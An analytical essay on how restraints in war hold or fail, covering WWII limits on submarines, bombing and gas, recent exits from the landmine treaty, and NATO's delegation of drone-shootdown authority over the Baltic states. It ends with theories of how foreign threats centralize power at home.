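The London Naval Treaty of 1930 barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people aboard. Britain and Germany reaffirmed the rule in 1936. Obeying it was dangerous because a submarine that stopped to search a ship was exposed to attack by aircraft and other ships. Hitler still ordered his submarines to follow it, since he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States.

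On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine broke the rule by torpedoing the British liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Legro (1994) explains in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that this was a strange mistake because the evening was clear, the submarine came within 800 yards, and its commander, Lemp, had orders to obey the rule. Lemp claimed that he took the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights, but it was not zigzagging and its lights were on.

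Britain called the sinking deliberate and adopted defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the 1936 agreement. German submarine officers then cited those measures when they asked for looser rules. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, so the limit had lasted about a month. Britain did not do the same to German ships until spring 1940.

Germany also hid what it was doing. A naval staff paper of September 22 suggested letting submarines sink darkened ships if their commanders wrote in their logs that they had mistaken them for warships. German officers testified at Nuremberg that the navy never issued such an order. But Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had Lemp's log altered to conceal the *Athenia* sinking.

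### Bombing

No treaty specifically limited bombing. When World War II began, President Franklin Roosevelt asked both sides to spare civilians and undefended cities, and Britain and Germany each agreed to do so if the other did. The word "undefended" left room for argument. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam on May 14, 1940, and historians still dispute whether the two cities counted as defended.

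On the night of May 11, 1940, about eight months into the war, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident. They attacked the city again three nights later, and on May 15 the British government approved a bombing campaign against Germany. Germany did not retaliate in kind, although it had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had panicked or that the Royal Air Force had acted on its own.

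Britain reacted much faster to a German mistake. On August 24, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people and causing light damage. Winston Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. On September 7, Germany began the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against London and other British cities.

Churchill may have known that the August raid was a mistake. It was very small, and according to one uncorroborated account, British intelligence had intercepted Hitler's ban on bombing London. Churchill had asked in July for the ability to bomb Berlin by September 1. He was probably looking for a reason to attack, and the stray raid gave him one.

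### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and many countries reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. Britain and Germany exchanged promises not to use gas first when the war began. Both had it ready, and several incidents could have given one side a reason to start:

- In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed or injured several German soldiers. The German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident for propaganda.
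- In the summer of 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors concluded that there had been one gas bomb at most and did nothing.
- In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed soldiers and civilians. The Allies censored medical reports and did not use the deaths as a reason to retaliate.
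- At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell struck an Allied weapons depot and released gas that drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him.
- In April 1945, an accident at a German depot contaminated the area for 20 kilometers around. The Allies did not respond with gas.

If each of these five episodes had independently carried a one in five chance of starting gas warfare, the restraint would have had only about a one in three chance of surviving them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It lasted because both sides chose to overlook evidence that could have justified retaliation.

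Informal vetoes also helped. In July 1944, after German flying bombs began hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany. They advised against it, and he complained that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". One historian whom Legro cites suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out. The evidence for this is thin, but if true, it would be another example of a ruler being checked by his dependence on other people.

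The restraint on using gas did not protect people who could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Germany did not use gas on the battlefield, but it murdered millions of people with gas, most of them Jews.

### Legro's explanation and its rivals

Legro attributes the different outcomes to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service trains and buys equipment for the methods it believes in. If an enemy seems to break a limit on one of those methods, the service is likely to treat the incident as deliberate and press for a response. A service that dislikes the method tends to accept an innocent explanation and keep the incident quiet.

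The German submarine force believed in attacking merchant ships. It taught its crews to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and it didn't explain how to follow the 1936 rule until the eve of war. The Royal Navy cared most about battleships and trained its submariners to attack warships. Its first submarine accident of the war came on September 10, 1939, when the *Triton* sank another British submarine. That December, the British submarine *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the German liner *Bremen* to stop, though it could have safely torpedoed the liner. The *Salmon*'s captain reported that he considered himself bound by international law.

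Air forces differed in a similar way. The RAF had argued since the First World War that bombing an enemy's industry and morale could win a war, while the German air force mainly prepared to support the army. Neither army liked gas. German officers thought it would slow a fast advance and clog their supply lines. British officers disliked how it complicated the battlefield and resented civilian chemists interfering.

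Legro compares how well four theories fit seven outcomes. The theory based on culture fits all seven, while the theory that every military pushes for escalation fits only three. He knew the outcomes when he worked out what each theory predicted, which weakens the evidence.

He also limits the test to accidents and unintended escalation, which leaves out a case that fits his theory badly. The US Navy had paid little attention to submarine attacks on merchant ships before the war, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Blitz also fits badly, since Germany bombed British cities for eight months with an air force that had not made such bombing a priority. Culture may explain how a service interprets an ambiguous incident better than it explains what a government does after a major attack.

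Fear of retaliation is a strong rival explanation for why gas was not used. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies lacked, but a German chemist reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that they probably had it too. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because retaliation could lead Japan to use gas in India. Legro replies that the British chiefs still refused to accept evidence of Japanese gas use in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. Fear also fails to explain the bombing of cities, because Britain and Germany could both retaliate and did. It fits the submarine case better, because British warships soon cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas, leaving few German ships for Britain to threaten.

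Military usefulness fits all three outcomes if it is judged by what each service believed at the time. The British chiefs did not want gas to displace explosive and incendiary bombs, which they considered proven. These beliefs could be wrong. A 1941 British study of photographs found that only about one in three crews who thought they had bombed their target had come within five miles of it. The RAF's faith in bombing therefore came partly from its culture, so the military usefulness explanation is hard to separate from Legro's theory.

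The first breach at sea supports Legro more clearly. Germany had 26 ocean-going submarines and could keep about a third of them on patrol at once, while Dönitz thought he needed 300. Breaking the rule on the first day gained Germany almost nothing and angered the countries Hitler wanted to keep out of the war.

Law is the weakest explanation, at least by itself. Governments had set out the submarine rule in a detailed treaty and reaffirmed it three years before the war, but it was the first to fail. The limit on bombing lasted longer without a treaty. Moral feeling probably mattered more for gas, since many officers remembered it with disgust from the First World War. But that feeling was selective. American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive with flamethrowers while some officials considered gas illegitimate.

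### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits mines that a person sets off by stepping on or touching them. China, Russia and the United States never joined. Several of Russia's neighbors did, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026). Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia and Ukraine in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012. These states accepted the ban for years although Russia, their most dangerous neighbor, had not, which is evidence that restraint can last even when a rival refuses to share it.

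Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland reconsidered their membership of the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defense ministers of the first four countries recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland soon announced that it would leave too. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* argues that the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern border.

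| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | March 6, 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | February 20, 2026 |

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only when somebody disturbs them years later. Lithuania was the first country to leave the 2008 treaty that bans them. Its government argued that Russia used cluster munitions and that Lithuania needed every available means of defense. Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reports that Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk talked of leaving the cluster munitions treaty as well, although Poland had never joined it.

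The five exits from the landmine treaty were the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). About 160 members stayed, including Norway, whose foreign minister argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. Norway borders Russia too, but its border is less than 200 kilometers long and Finland's is more than 1,300, so Norway may also have had less military use for mines.

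Withdrawing from a treaty is different from secretly breaking it. The Baltic states gave the required six months' notice, and The Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention* reports that they promised to keep following humanitarian law and supporting mine clearance. The first exits came about nine months after the ministers recommended withdrawal and did not require anyone to present an accident as an attack.

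Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced his country's withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty in June 2025, complaining that Russia had never joined and used mines with "extreme cynicism", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But under the treaty, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is fighting a war, so Ukraine has instead declared the treaty "suspended". Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The limit on withdrawal did little to restrain a government fighting for its survival.

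Mines and explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The five withdrawals can't explain that toll, because the first took effect only days before the year ended.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

The landmine treaty had 165 members before the exits, according to Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*. About 3 percent of them left, but that included five of the six NATO countries that have a land border with Russia. The share of bordering countries that left matters more for judging whether restraint survives a serious threat, since most of the 165 had no comparable enemy next door.

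Treaties tend to cover weapons that governments think they can do without, so the record of existing treaties probably makes restraint look easier than it is. Historians create the opposite bias by writing more about dramatic breaches than about limits that nobody was tempted to break.

Legro avoids part of this problem by including both failures and a success, and choosing three limits that the same two countries accepted at the start of the same war. This keeps many conditions constant but means the cases are not independent. Hitler and Churchill shaped several of the outcomes, and the collapse of one limit may have made the next easier to break. Adding Ethiopia and China would make the record on gas look much worse.

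### What a rule on approvals would need

A restraint seems more likely to survive when it sets a clear line, breaches are visible, the threat of retaliation is credible, and breaking it has little military value.

| Restraint | Clear line | Visible breaches | Credible retaliation in kind | Military value of breaking it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing merchant ships | Yes | Yes | Weak | High for Germany | About a month |
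| Sparing cities | No | Yes | Strong | High, in the RAF's view | About eight months |
| Not using gas | Yes | Usually | Strong | Low, in both armies' view | The whole war |
| Not using landmines | Yes | Usually | None | Higher after 2022 | 13 to 22 years |

The last row covers the five states that left. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition matters, but only low military value separates the successful restraint on gas from both wartime failures.

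Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, argued that a complete ban on gas was easier to keep than a limit on the amount used, because any use would break the ban. A rule of "no attack without three approvals" becomes less clear if it exempts urgent defense or allows approval in advance, because officials can then argue about which attacks count. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons in police forces would be closer to the ban on gas.

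A rival would find it much harder to detect a breach of an approval rule than the sinking of a passenger liner. The approvers are better placed to notice a breach, but they may not learn of an unapproved attack until after it has happened.

Retaliation works differently for distributed approval than for gas, because distributed approval limits a state's own procedure. Britain refrained from using gas partly so that Germany would not use it on British soldiers and cities. If Germany had used gas anyway, Britain would have lost much of the benefit of its restraint. Distributed approval mainly protects a country's own people from their leaders, and it still does so after a rival drops its approvals. A country that dropped its own approvals in response would also do little to punish the rival. If Russia let its drones attack without approval, removing an American court's veto over drones in American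 cities would not hurt Russia.

A rival's breach can still make it more dangerous to wait for approvals in fast combat, so a state might reasonably loosen the requirement there. It would have no similar reason to loosen it for domestic force or for attacks that take days to plan. Foreign enemies have little reason to enforce a procedural limit, and the people it protects usually cannot retaliate with comparable force, so courts, legislators and soldiers would have to defend it.

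Requiring several approvals is a much greater military disadvantage in missile defense than before a planned strike. If one rule covered both, officers would have a good reason to abandon it in missile defense, and they might then abandon it for planned strikes as well.

If Legro is right, officers' beliefs about speed will matter as well as its effects. A military that teaches its officers that "speed wins", as stated in the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, will be inclined to treat an ambiguous incident as proof that the enemy has fully automated. Exercises in which crews regularly wait for approvals would work against this tendency. The German submarine force shows the danger of announcing a limit just before a war to crews who have trained for years to do the opposite.

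Legro recommends that civilian experts with backing from the top of government review military plans. Approvers would need similar help before agreeing to relax a rule, because the service that wanted to drop it would probably be supplying the evidence about the enemy. They could also require six months' notice before any permanent change, as the landmine treaty does for withdrawal. That would keep a leader from lawfully abolishing the approvals on the eve of a coup, but it did not keep members from leaving the treaty. Legislators in Finland and Poland approved their countries' exits in June 2025, so requiring several people to agree did not preserve a restraint that most of them had come to see as dangerous.

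## How NATO reconciles unanimous consent with rapid response

NATO gives each of its 32 member governments a veto over joint military action, but it also has to stop drones that can reach a capital within minutes. Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, is about 30 kilometers from Belarus, and a drone flying at 200 kilometers an hour covers that distance in nine minutes. NATO copes mainly by authorizing force in advance. In 2026 the members gave NATO officers more freedom to shoot down drones over the Baltic states without consulting politicians each time.

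### Consent by silence

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 requires "unanimous agreement" to invite a new member but does not specify how NATO should make most other decisions. For those, the members follow a custom called the consensus rule. Sweden's defense research agency explains that NATO has no voting procedure (FOI, 2024). Diplomats negotiate in committees and with their capitals until nobody objects, settling most questions before they reach the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest body.

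If governments need time to consider a written proposal, the chair can circulate it under the silence procedure. The proposal passes unless a government objects in writing before a deadline. An objection, which diplomats call "breaking silence", normally sends the proposal back to a committee. The secretary general cannot overrule an objection.

Each member can therefore halt the decision. For a government that is paying attention, this is as strong as a veto under a rule requiring everyone's explicit approval. The two rules differ when a government fails to reply. If all 32 governments had to approve a proposal explicitly, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of missing the deadline, the chance that all of them would reply in time would be only 19 percent (0.95³²). Under the silence procedure, a missing reply doesn't block the decision, but a government that would have objected and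 missed the deadline consents by accident.

Having many members slows decisions less than one might expect. Under the response times assumed earlier, getting answers from all 32 approvers would take about four minutes on average, less than twice as long as getting them from five. Real governments take far longer because their ambassadors ask for instructions and their ministers disagree.

Silence also makes it easier for a reluctant government to go along with the others. In 1999, when NATO was preparing to bomb Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, polls showed that 95 percent of Greeks opposed the intervention. The Greek government decided not to break silence, since a public vote in favor would have been much harder to defend at home. Members also don't have to join an operation they agree to, and Greece stayed out of the combat missions.

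Under NATO's consensus rule, a member can use its veto to bargain as well as to prevent a bad decision. Sweden waited about 20 months for Turkey and Hungary to ratify its membership, partly because Turkey wanted concessions on other matters. Loren Traugutt is therefore too generous in arguing, in a 2016 report summarized in the NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016), that the rule keeps the allies from stumbling into political fiascos and has always worked.

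### What Article 5 requires

Under Article 5 of the treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". A government could therefore decide to send medical supplies instead of troops. According to FOI, the United States insisted on the qualified wording to reassure members of Congress who did not want to give their power to declare war to an international organization.

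A country under attack can return fire without waiting for NATO, and other countries can help it without the alliance's approval. The consensus rule can delay only what the allies do together in NATO's name.

The members keep tight control over joint operations through the Council, which must explicitly authorize any planning for a deployment and any use of the alliance's forces. When a crisis develops, the Council first decides whether to assess it. It can then order the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), always an American general, to start planning. The Council later approves a concept and a detailed plan, and gives a separate order to carry the plan out.

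These steps suit a mission that takes months to prepare. Against an incoming drone, SACEUR has to rely on plans the Council has already approved. NATO activated its defense plans on the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, says these plans give SACEUR broad authority (Momtaz (2025), in *Taking the Pulse*).

### Kosovo, September 11 and Turkey

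NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, starting on March 24, 1999. Critics called the campaign a "war by committee" because governments could object to particular targets. Accounts differ on the details, but FOI reports that the governments directly concerned mostly resolved these disputes among themselves. The full Council of 19 members did not have to approve every target.

FOI adds that few experts dispute that consensus helped the campaign more than it hurt. This judgment is based on the value of keeping the allies together, not on a measurement of how long approvals took. Delay probably did little harm when the target was a bridge or a power station, which would still be there the next day, but it could have mattered more when the targets were Yugoslav troops moving around Kosovo.

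The alliance decided much faster after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. It invoked Article 5 within 24 hours, for the first time in its history, but on the condition that the attack was shown to have come from abroad. The allies accepted evidence of this on October 2. On October 4, 22 days after invoking Article 5, they agreed on eight specific measures, including sending radar aircraft to help patrol American skies. The speed of the first decision is therefore weak evidence that 32 governments could approve an attack within a day.

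NATO's worst deadlock came in February 2003, when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Turkey feared an Iraqi attack and asked the alliance to plan its defense. France, Germany and Belgium opposed the war and did not want to treat it as inevitable, so on February 10 they formally objected under NATO's silence procedure. Six days later, the allies got around the deadlock by moving the request to the Defense Planning Committee, where France had not sat since it left NATO's military structure in 1966. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections.

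The delay did not leave Turkey exposed, because the invasion began more than a month later and Iraq never attacked. But the allies got past France's objection only by moving the decision to a committee where France had no veto. A state that requires several approvals would need to prevent this, or a leader could take an order to whichever panel lacked the most stubborn approver. NATO no longer has this option, because France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and the alliance dissolved the committee a year later.

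After three allies used their vetoes against the United States in the dispute, several US senators proposed abolishing the consensus rule. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, replied that no member, including the United States, would let NATO make defense commitments without its agreement.

### From escorting aircraft to shooting them down

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so other NATO members have taken turns patrolling their airspace since the three countries joined in 2004. Until 2026 this mission was called Baltic Air Policing. Pilots identified aircraft that flew without a flight plan or did not answer the radio, and escorted them away.

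The mission had to respond to airspace violations in September 2025. On the night of September 9, nearly 20 drones entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down. Ten days later, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace before Italian, Swedish and Finnish jets escorted them out, and neither side fired. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said commanders had judged that the MiGs posed no immediate threat, and that SACEUR already had all the authority he needed (NATO (2025)).

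If Rutte was right, NATO held back over Estonia because of how it judged the threat, not because it failed to get permission in time. Two NATO officials gave the same explanation to Jozwiak (2025), in *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes*. They thought Russia was testing the alliance and that escorting the jets away was correct.

Others wanted NATO to respond more forcefully. Linas Kojala, who runs a Lithuanian research center, called for turning the policing mission into "true air defense", with decision chains that governments had agreed on beforehand. The following spring, Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, who commands NATO's air forces, wrote in *Sense, Make Sense, Act* (2026) that modern war is too fast for "burdensome political approval cycles during an engagement". He wanted governments to adapt their approvals in advance so that forces close to the threat could act.

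Stray drones then made the question urgent in Latvian politics. Ukraine was attacking targets in Russia with drones, and Russian jamming sent some of them off course into the Baltic states. On May 7, 2026, one crashed near an oil storage site in eastern Latvia. The prime minister forced out the defense minister, and the governing coalition collapsed (Euromaidan Press' *French NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia in country’s first intercept* (2026)).

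On May 19 a jet on the Baltic mission opened fire for the first time in 22 years. Estonia's military detected a drone entering from Russia at noon. A Romanian F-16 pilot found it, identified it by sight, and shot it down with a single missile at 12:14, according to The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026). The drone was probably Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologized.

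Those 14 minutes included getting permission to fire. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A first for the “Carpathian Vipers” Detachment* (2026) states that the pilots completed all the procedures for "engagement approval" before they launched the missile. But the jets were already in the air, so the figure excludes takeoff time. A drone flying at 200 kilometers an hour would have covered about 47 kilometers in 14 minutes, enough to reach Vilnius from Belarus.

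On June 8 a French Rafale shot down another drone, this time over Latvia. A month later, at a summit in Ankara, NATO's members agreed to turn the policing mission into an air defense mission. The new mission began on August 1, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. On August 14 an Italian Eurofighter destroyed a drone over an unpopulated part of Latvia (Nazli, 2026, *Turkish F-16 jets based in Estonia join missions to down Russian drones*). Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reports that an Italian jet shot down another drone, this one probably Russian, over Lithuania in mid-September.

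### Who decides to fire

The rules of engagement are secret, so outsiders must infer who held engagement authority from what officials have said. Around 2015 the chief of staff of NATO's air command said that policing jets could not engage an aircraft unless they first returned to national command (Air Force Magazine's *Providing a Clear Message*). By 2025 the arrangement was looser. Jozwiak describes a system in which the Council set the rules unanimously and SACEUR carried them out, but each country decided how much authority over its aircraft to give him. Some countries let SACEUR or his subordinates order a shot, while others required a call to the capital, where the decision might belong to a general, the defense minister or the prime minister.

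Officials described the two shootdowns in spring 2026 differently. After the first, Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, said "we decided that we need to take it down" (AP's *NATO jet shoots down what’s believed to be a Ukrainian drone* (2026)). After the second, his Latvian counterpart said NATO command had made the final decision, according to Reuters (2026). Both may be right, since a host government can ask for a shot that a NATO officer then orders. The second case suggests NATO's commanders could already order some shots before the Ankara summit.

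Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes the summit's decision as moving engagement authority from national capitals to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) reports that nobody has to consult politicians any longer before shooting down a drone that enters NATO airspace. The decision probably turned what some governments already allowed into a general rule, which makes it less of a break than some accounts suggest.

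| | Air policing, until July 2026 | Air defense, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | All members, by consensus | All members, by consensus |
| Who runs the mission | SACEUR | SACEUR |
| Who approves shooting down a drone | Depended on the country, and could include its politicians | Officers under SACEUR, down to the pilot |
| Main means of defense | Fighter jets | Jets, missiles on land and at sea, and counter-drone systems |
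| National restrictions on forces | Allowed | Still allowed |

Authority now passes from SACEUR to NATO's air command at Ramstein, Germany, then to an operations center at Uedem, and then to the pilot. Once the pilot has identified a threat and checked the danger to people on the ground, Pevkur said, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". Großwald adds an exception for national caveats, the limits a government places on how NATO may use its forces.

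Under national caveats, one country may let its pilots fire on radar alone, while another requires them to see the target first. Some caveats specify which weapons a jet may carry, or require the senior national officer to get permission from home before joining a new operation (Tidey, in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?*). Sweden leaves the decision to the pilot. In April 2026, Finland was still removing legal obstacles to flying its jets in other allies' airspace, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Pevkur in Helsinki* (2026).

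The allies have not published a list of the remaining caveats, and they have some reason not to. If Russia knew that one country's pilots had to see a drone before firing, it could send drones on cloudy nights when that country was patrolling the Baltics. Secrecy also prevents voters from knowing which decisions their government has handed over.

### Whether the allies gave up their vetoes

The Baltic mission can look like a steady loss of national control. In about 2015 a jet had to leave NATO command before it could fire, and by August 2026 the pilot could fire without any politician's involvement. The pressure for this change came from the kind of threat described in the handicap argument. Großwald concludes that NATO now considers pausing more dangerous than shooting, and points out that the alliance's commanders would now be responsible for a misidentified target over Vilnius.

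But the allies delegated this authority by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it. They did not let SACEUR start a war or attack bases in Russia. A government can still set limits, known as caveats, on how its jets are used, or decline to send any. Rafael Loss, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, told Tidey that it was "far-fetched" to expect caveats to disappear soon, because governments want to control when their citizens kill or die for NATO. Hinds also wanted to keep political approval, but to have it given before the engagement.

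This arrangement is therefore better described as delegation. The members kept their vetoes over large decisions that take days or weeks and gave up case-by-case control of small ones that may take minutes. This resembles the defensive exemption discussed earlier but is broader in some respects, because the mission protects against crewed aircraft as well as drones and missiles. Shooting down a Russian pilot could start a war, a far greater risk than the apology or diplomatic protest that might follow from shooting down a stray drone. Rutte said in October 2025 that planes posing no threat should "gently be guided" out of NATO airspace, but the rules are secret, so it is unclear how much freedom a pilot now has when a crewed plane does seem threatening.

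The allies may also find it hard to take the authority back. In 2012 they extended the Baltic mission indefinitely, and the new one has no announced end date. If changing the rules takes consensus, a single government that likes them can keep them in place. National contributions last about four months, which partly offsets this because each government can reconsider before it sends jets again.

There is little public evidence that the old approvals let a dangerous target escape. NATO officials said caveats had caused no problems over Poland, and the first shootdown over Estonia succeeded under the old rules. But if 20 drones had crossed the border at once and each shot had required a call to a different minister, some would probably have reached their targets. The allies had good reason to settle approvals in advance, though they acted more out of a plausible fear than because of past failures.

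The change also gave more power to one member, the United States. SACEUR commands American forces in Europe as well as NATO's, and Hinds leads both the US Air Force in Europe and NATO's air command. Both answer to the American president in their national roles, so delegating decisions on urgent shots to a commander leaves open whom that commander obeys. This troubles Europeans who doubt that the United States would defend them. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian research center ICDS, argues that European members must be able to act through NATO without American interference or a veto.

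### How a single state differs

NATO's vetoes work partly because the members own the weapons. When Greece declined to bomb Yugoslavia in 1999, nobody else could order Greek pilots to fly. A judge who must approve an attack has no aircraft to withhold, so a refusal stops the attack only if soldiers respect it or the weapons cannot fire without the judge's key. A closer domestic equivalent would be a federation whose states each kept their own drones and lent them to the national government.

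A NATO veto also blocks only action by the alliance, so members can still use their own forces. In 2003 France held up NATO's planning for Turkey's defense, but it could not stop the United States from invading Iraq outside the alliance. In 2015 Turkey used its own air force, without asking NATO, to shoot down a Russian bomber that had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Allies can accept the consensus rule more easily because it rarely leaves them defenseless. A state that required several approvals for all its automated weapons would have no other force to fall back on if an approver refused.

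NATO members' independence from one another is harder to reproduce within a single state. Each NATO country's voters choose their own government, and no member's leader can dismiss another's. In one state, several approvers may owe their jobs to the same leader.

NATO's rules address its members' worry about being drawn into someone else's war. They are not meant to protect people from their own leaders, and each government normally keeps full control of its forces at home. When army officers seized power in Greece, a NATO member, in 1967, the consensus rule did nothing to stop them, because they were not using NATO's forces in a NATO operation. The alliance did not expel Greece after the coup.

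Copying the silence procedure for domestic use of force would be particularly dangerous. An ally that misses a deadline has usually been slow or has chosen not to object. During a coup, a judge may miss the deadline because they are under arrest or have no working telephone, and the plotters could count that silence as consent.

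## Whether foreign threats lead states to centralize force at home

NATO's members kept their vetoes over one another while facing a common enemy, but several theorists expect foreign danger to weaken the checks inside a state. If they are right, the handicap argument is risky even when its supporters are sincere. Rulers have often used foreign threats to gain powers that they then kept, and a leader could use the claim that rivals have automated their forces in the same way.

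### Lasswell's garrison state

Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, published the best-known version of this idea while Germany was bombing British cities. In *The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941), he considered whether the world was moving toward states dominated by soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence". They would replace businessmen, the specialists on bargaining. Because modern armies depend on factories, they would also have to learn to manage production, staff and public opinion.

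Air war was central to Lasswell's reasoning. Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, a change he called the "socialization of danger". Rulers could then treat the whole nation as one military enterprise. All work would become public work, and refusing it would be a breach of military discipline. Forced labor would fall mainly on unskilled workers and suspected opponents of the government.

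Plebiscites, which allow only a show of unanimity, would replace elections. Legislatures would disappear or meet briefly each year to ratify the leaders' decisions. Rulers would use war scares to persuade people to give up consumer goods. Scares that never led to fighting would stop working, so the rulers would eventually want some bloodshed.

Lasswell offered this as one possible future, "no dogmatic forecast", and said each reader should assign it a probability. He hoped it would help researchers decide what to study while there was still time. He acknowledged that no existing state combined permanent military rule with modern technology. The survival of democracy in many countries therefore does not refute him, but one can still ask whether foreign danger has the effects he described.

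Lasswell thought that even these rulers would need their people's cooperation, because workers can easily sabotage an assembly line. The rulers would therefore have to keep up morale, reduce differences in income and share out safety fairly evenly. He expected unskilled workers to fare worst because factories and armies needed them less and less. Machines that replaced soldiers would put many more people in that position.

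### How war shaped European constitutions

Decades earlier, the Prussian historian Otto Hintze had seen Prussia as an example of a rule proposed by the English historian J. R. Seeley, according to Bendix's encyclopedia entry *Hintze, Otto*. The rule was that the more military and political pressure there is on a country's borders, the less freedom there is inside them. Prussia had powerful neighbors on several sides and developed a strong monarchy and a disciplined army. England was safer and relied more on its landowners, and later its industrialists, than on the crown.

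Hintze gave an older example in a 1902 essay, republished in Spanish as *La configuración de los estados y el desarrollo constitucional* (Hintze, 2005). Rome had relied on citizen militias and changed its top commanders every year. Once it had to occupy Spain permanently, it needed standing armies and longer commands, which prepared the way for one-man rule. Military need clearly removed a check on commanders in this case. But Spain was a Roman conquest, so the pressure came more from Rome's own expansion than from a foreign threat.

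Hintze would not have expected the absence of rival states to protect freedom either. He observed that free constitutions had appeared only where several states recognized one another as equals, and that the great empires that acknowledged no equal had all been despotic.

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) that rulers who fought their neighbors needed money and men, so they built tax offices and armies, which also helped them subdue rivals at home. Before the seventeenth century, a king could not fight a war unless some of his lords brought their own troops, and those lords could turn the troops against him. The Tudors in England and Cardinal Richelieu in France disbanded the lords' private armies and tore down their castles, which removed a check much like the one that soldiers provide today.

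Tilly argued that war could also create checks on rulers, who had to concede rights, courts and representative assemblies when ordinary people resisted taxes and conscription strongly enough. That bargain depended on rulers needing taxes and soldiers that their subjects could withhold. Tilly noted that by the late twentieth century a state could get its weapons from a foreign patron and survive while concentrating on controlling its own population. A government that bought an automated army abroad might be in a similar position. Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better read as a set of hypotheses.

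Brian Downing tried to explain why some states fought major wars and still kept their assemblies in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), which concerns the shift from small feudal forces to large standing armies in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. According to Gorski's summary in *Beyond Marx and Hintze?* (2001), the outcome depended on where rulers got the money for war. Rulers in France and Prussia dismantled their assemblies and built central offices to collect direct taxes. The Netherlands and England raised money from indirect or foreign sources, such as capital markets, so their rulers had less reason to attack the assemblies.

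Thomas Ertman, another scholar of state formation, objected that Downing had combined two separate questions: whether a state had an assembly that could refuse the ruler, and whether its administration was efficient. France's absolute monarchy sold public offices and left much of its tax collection to private businessmen. Britain built a large, modern bureaucracy under Parliament, and France's and Prussia's public finances were much weaker than Britain's, according to a London Review of Books review of Ertman's book, *Birth of the Leviathan*.

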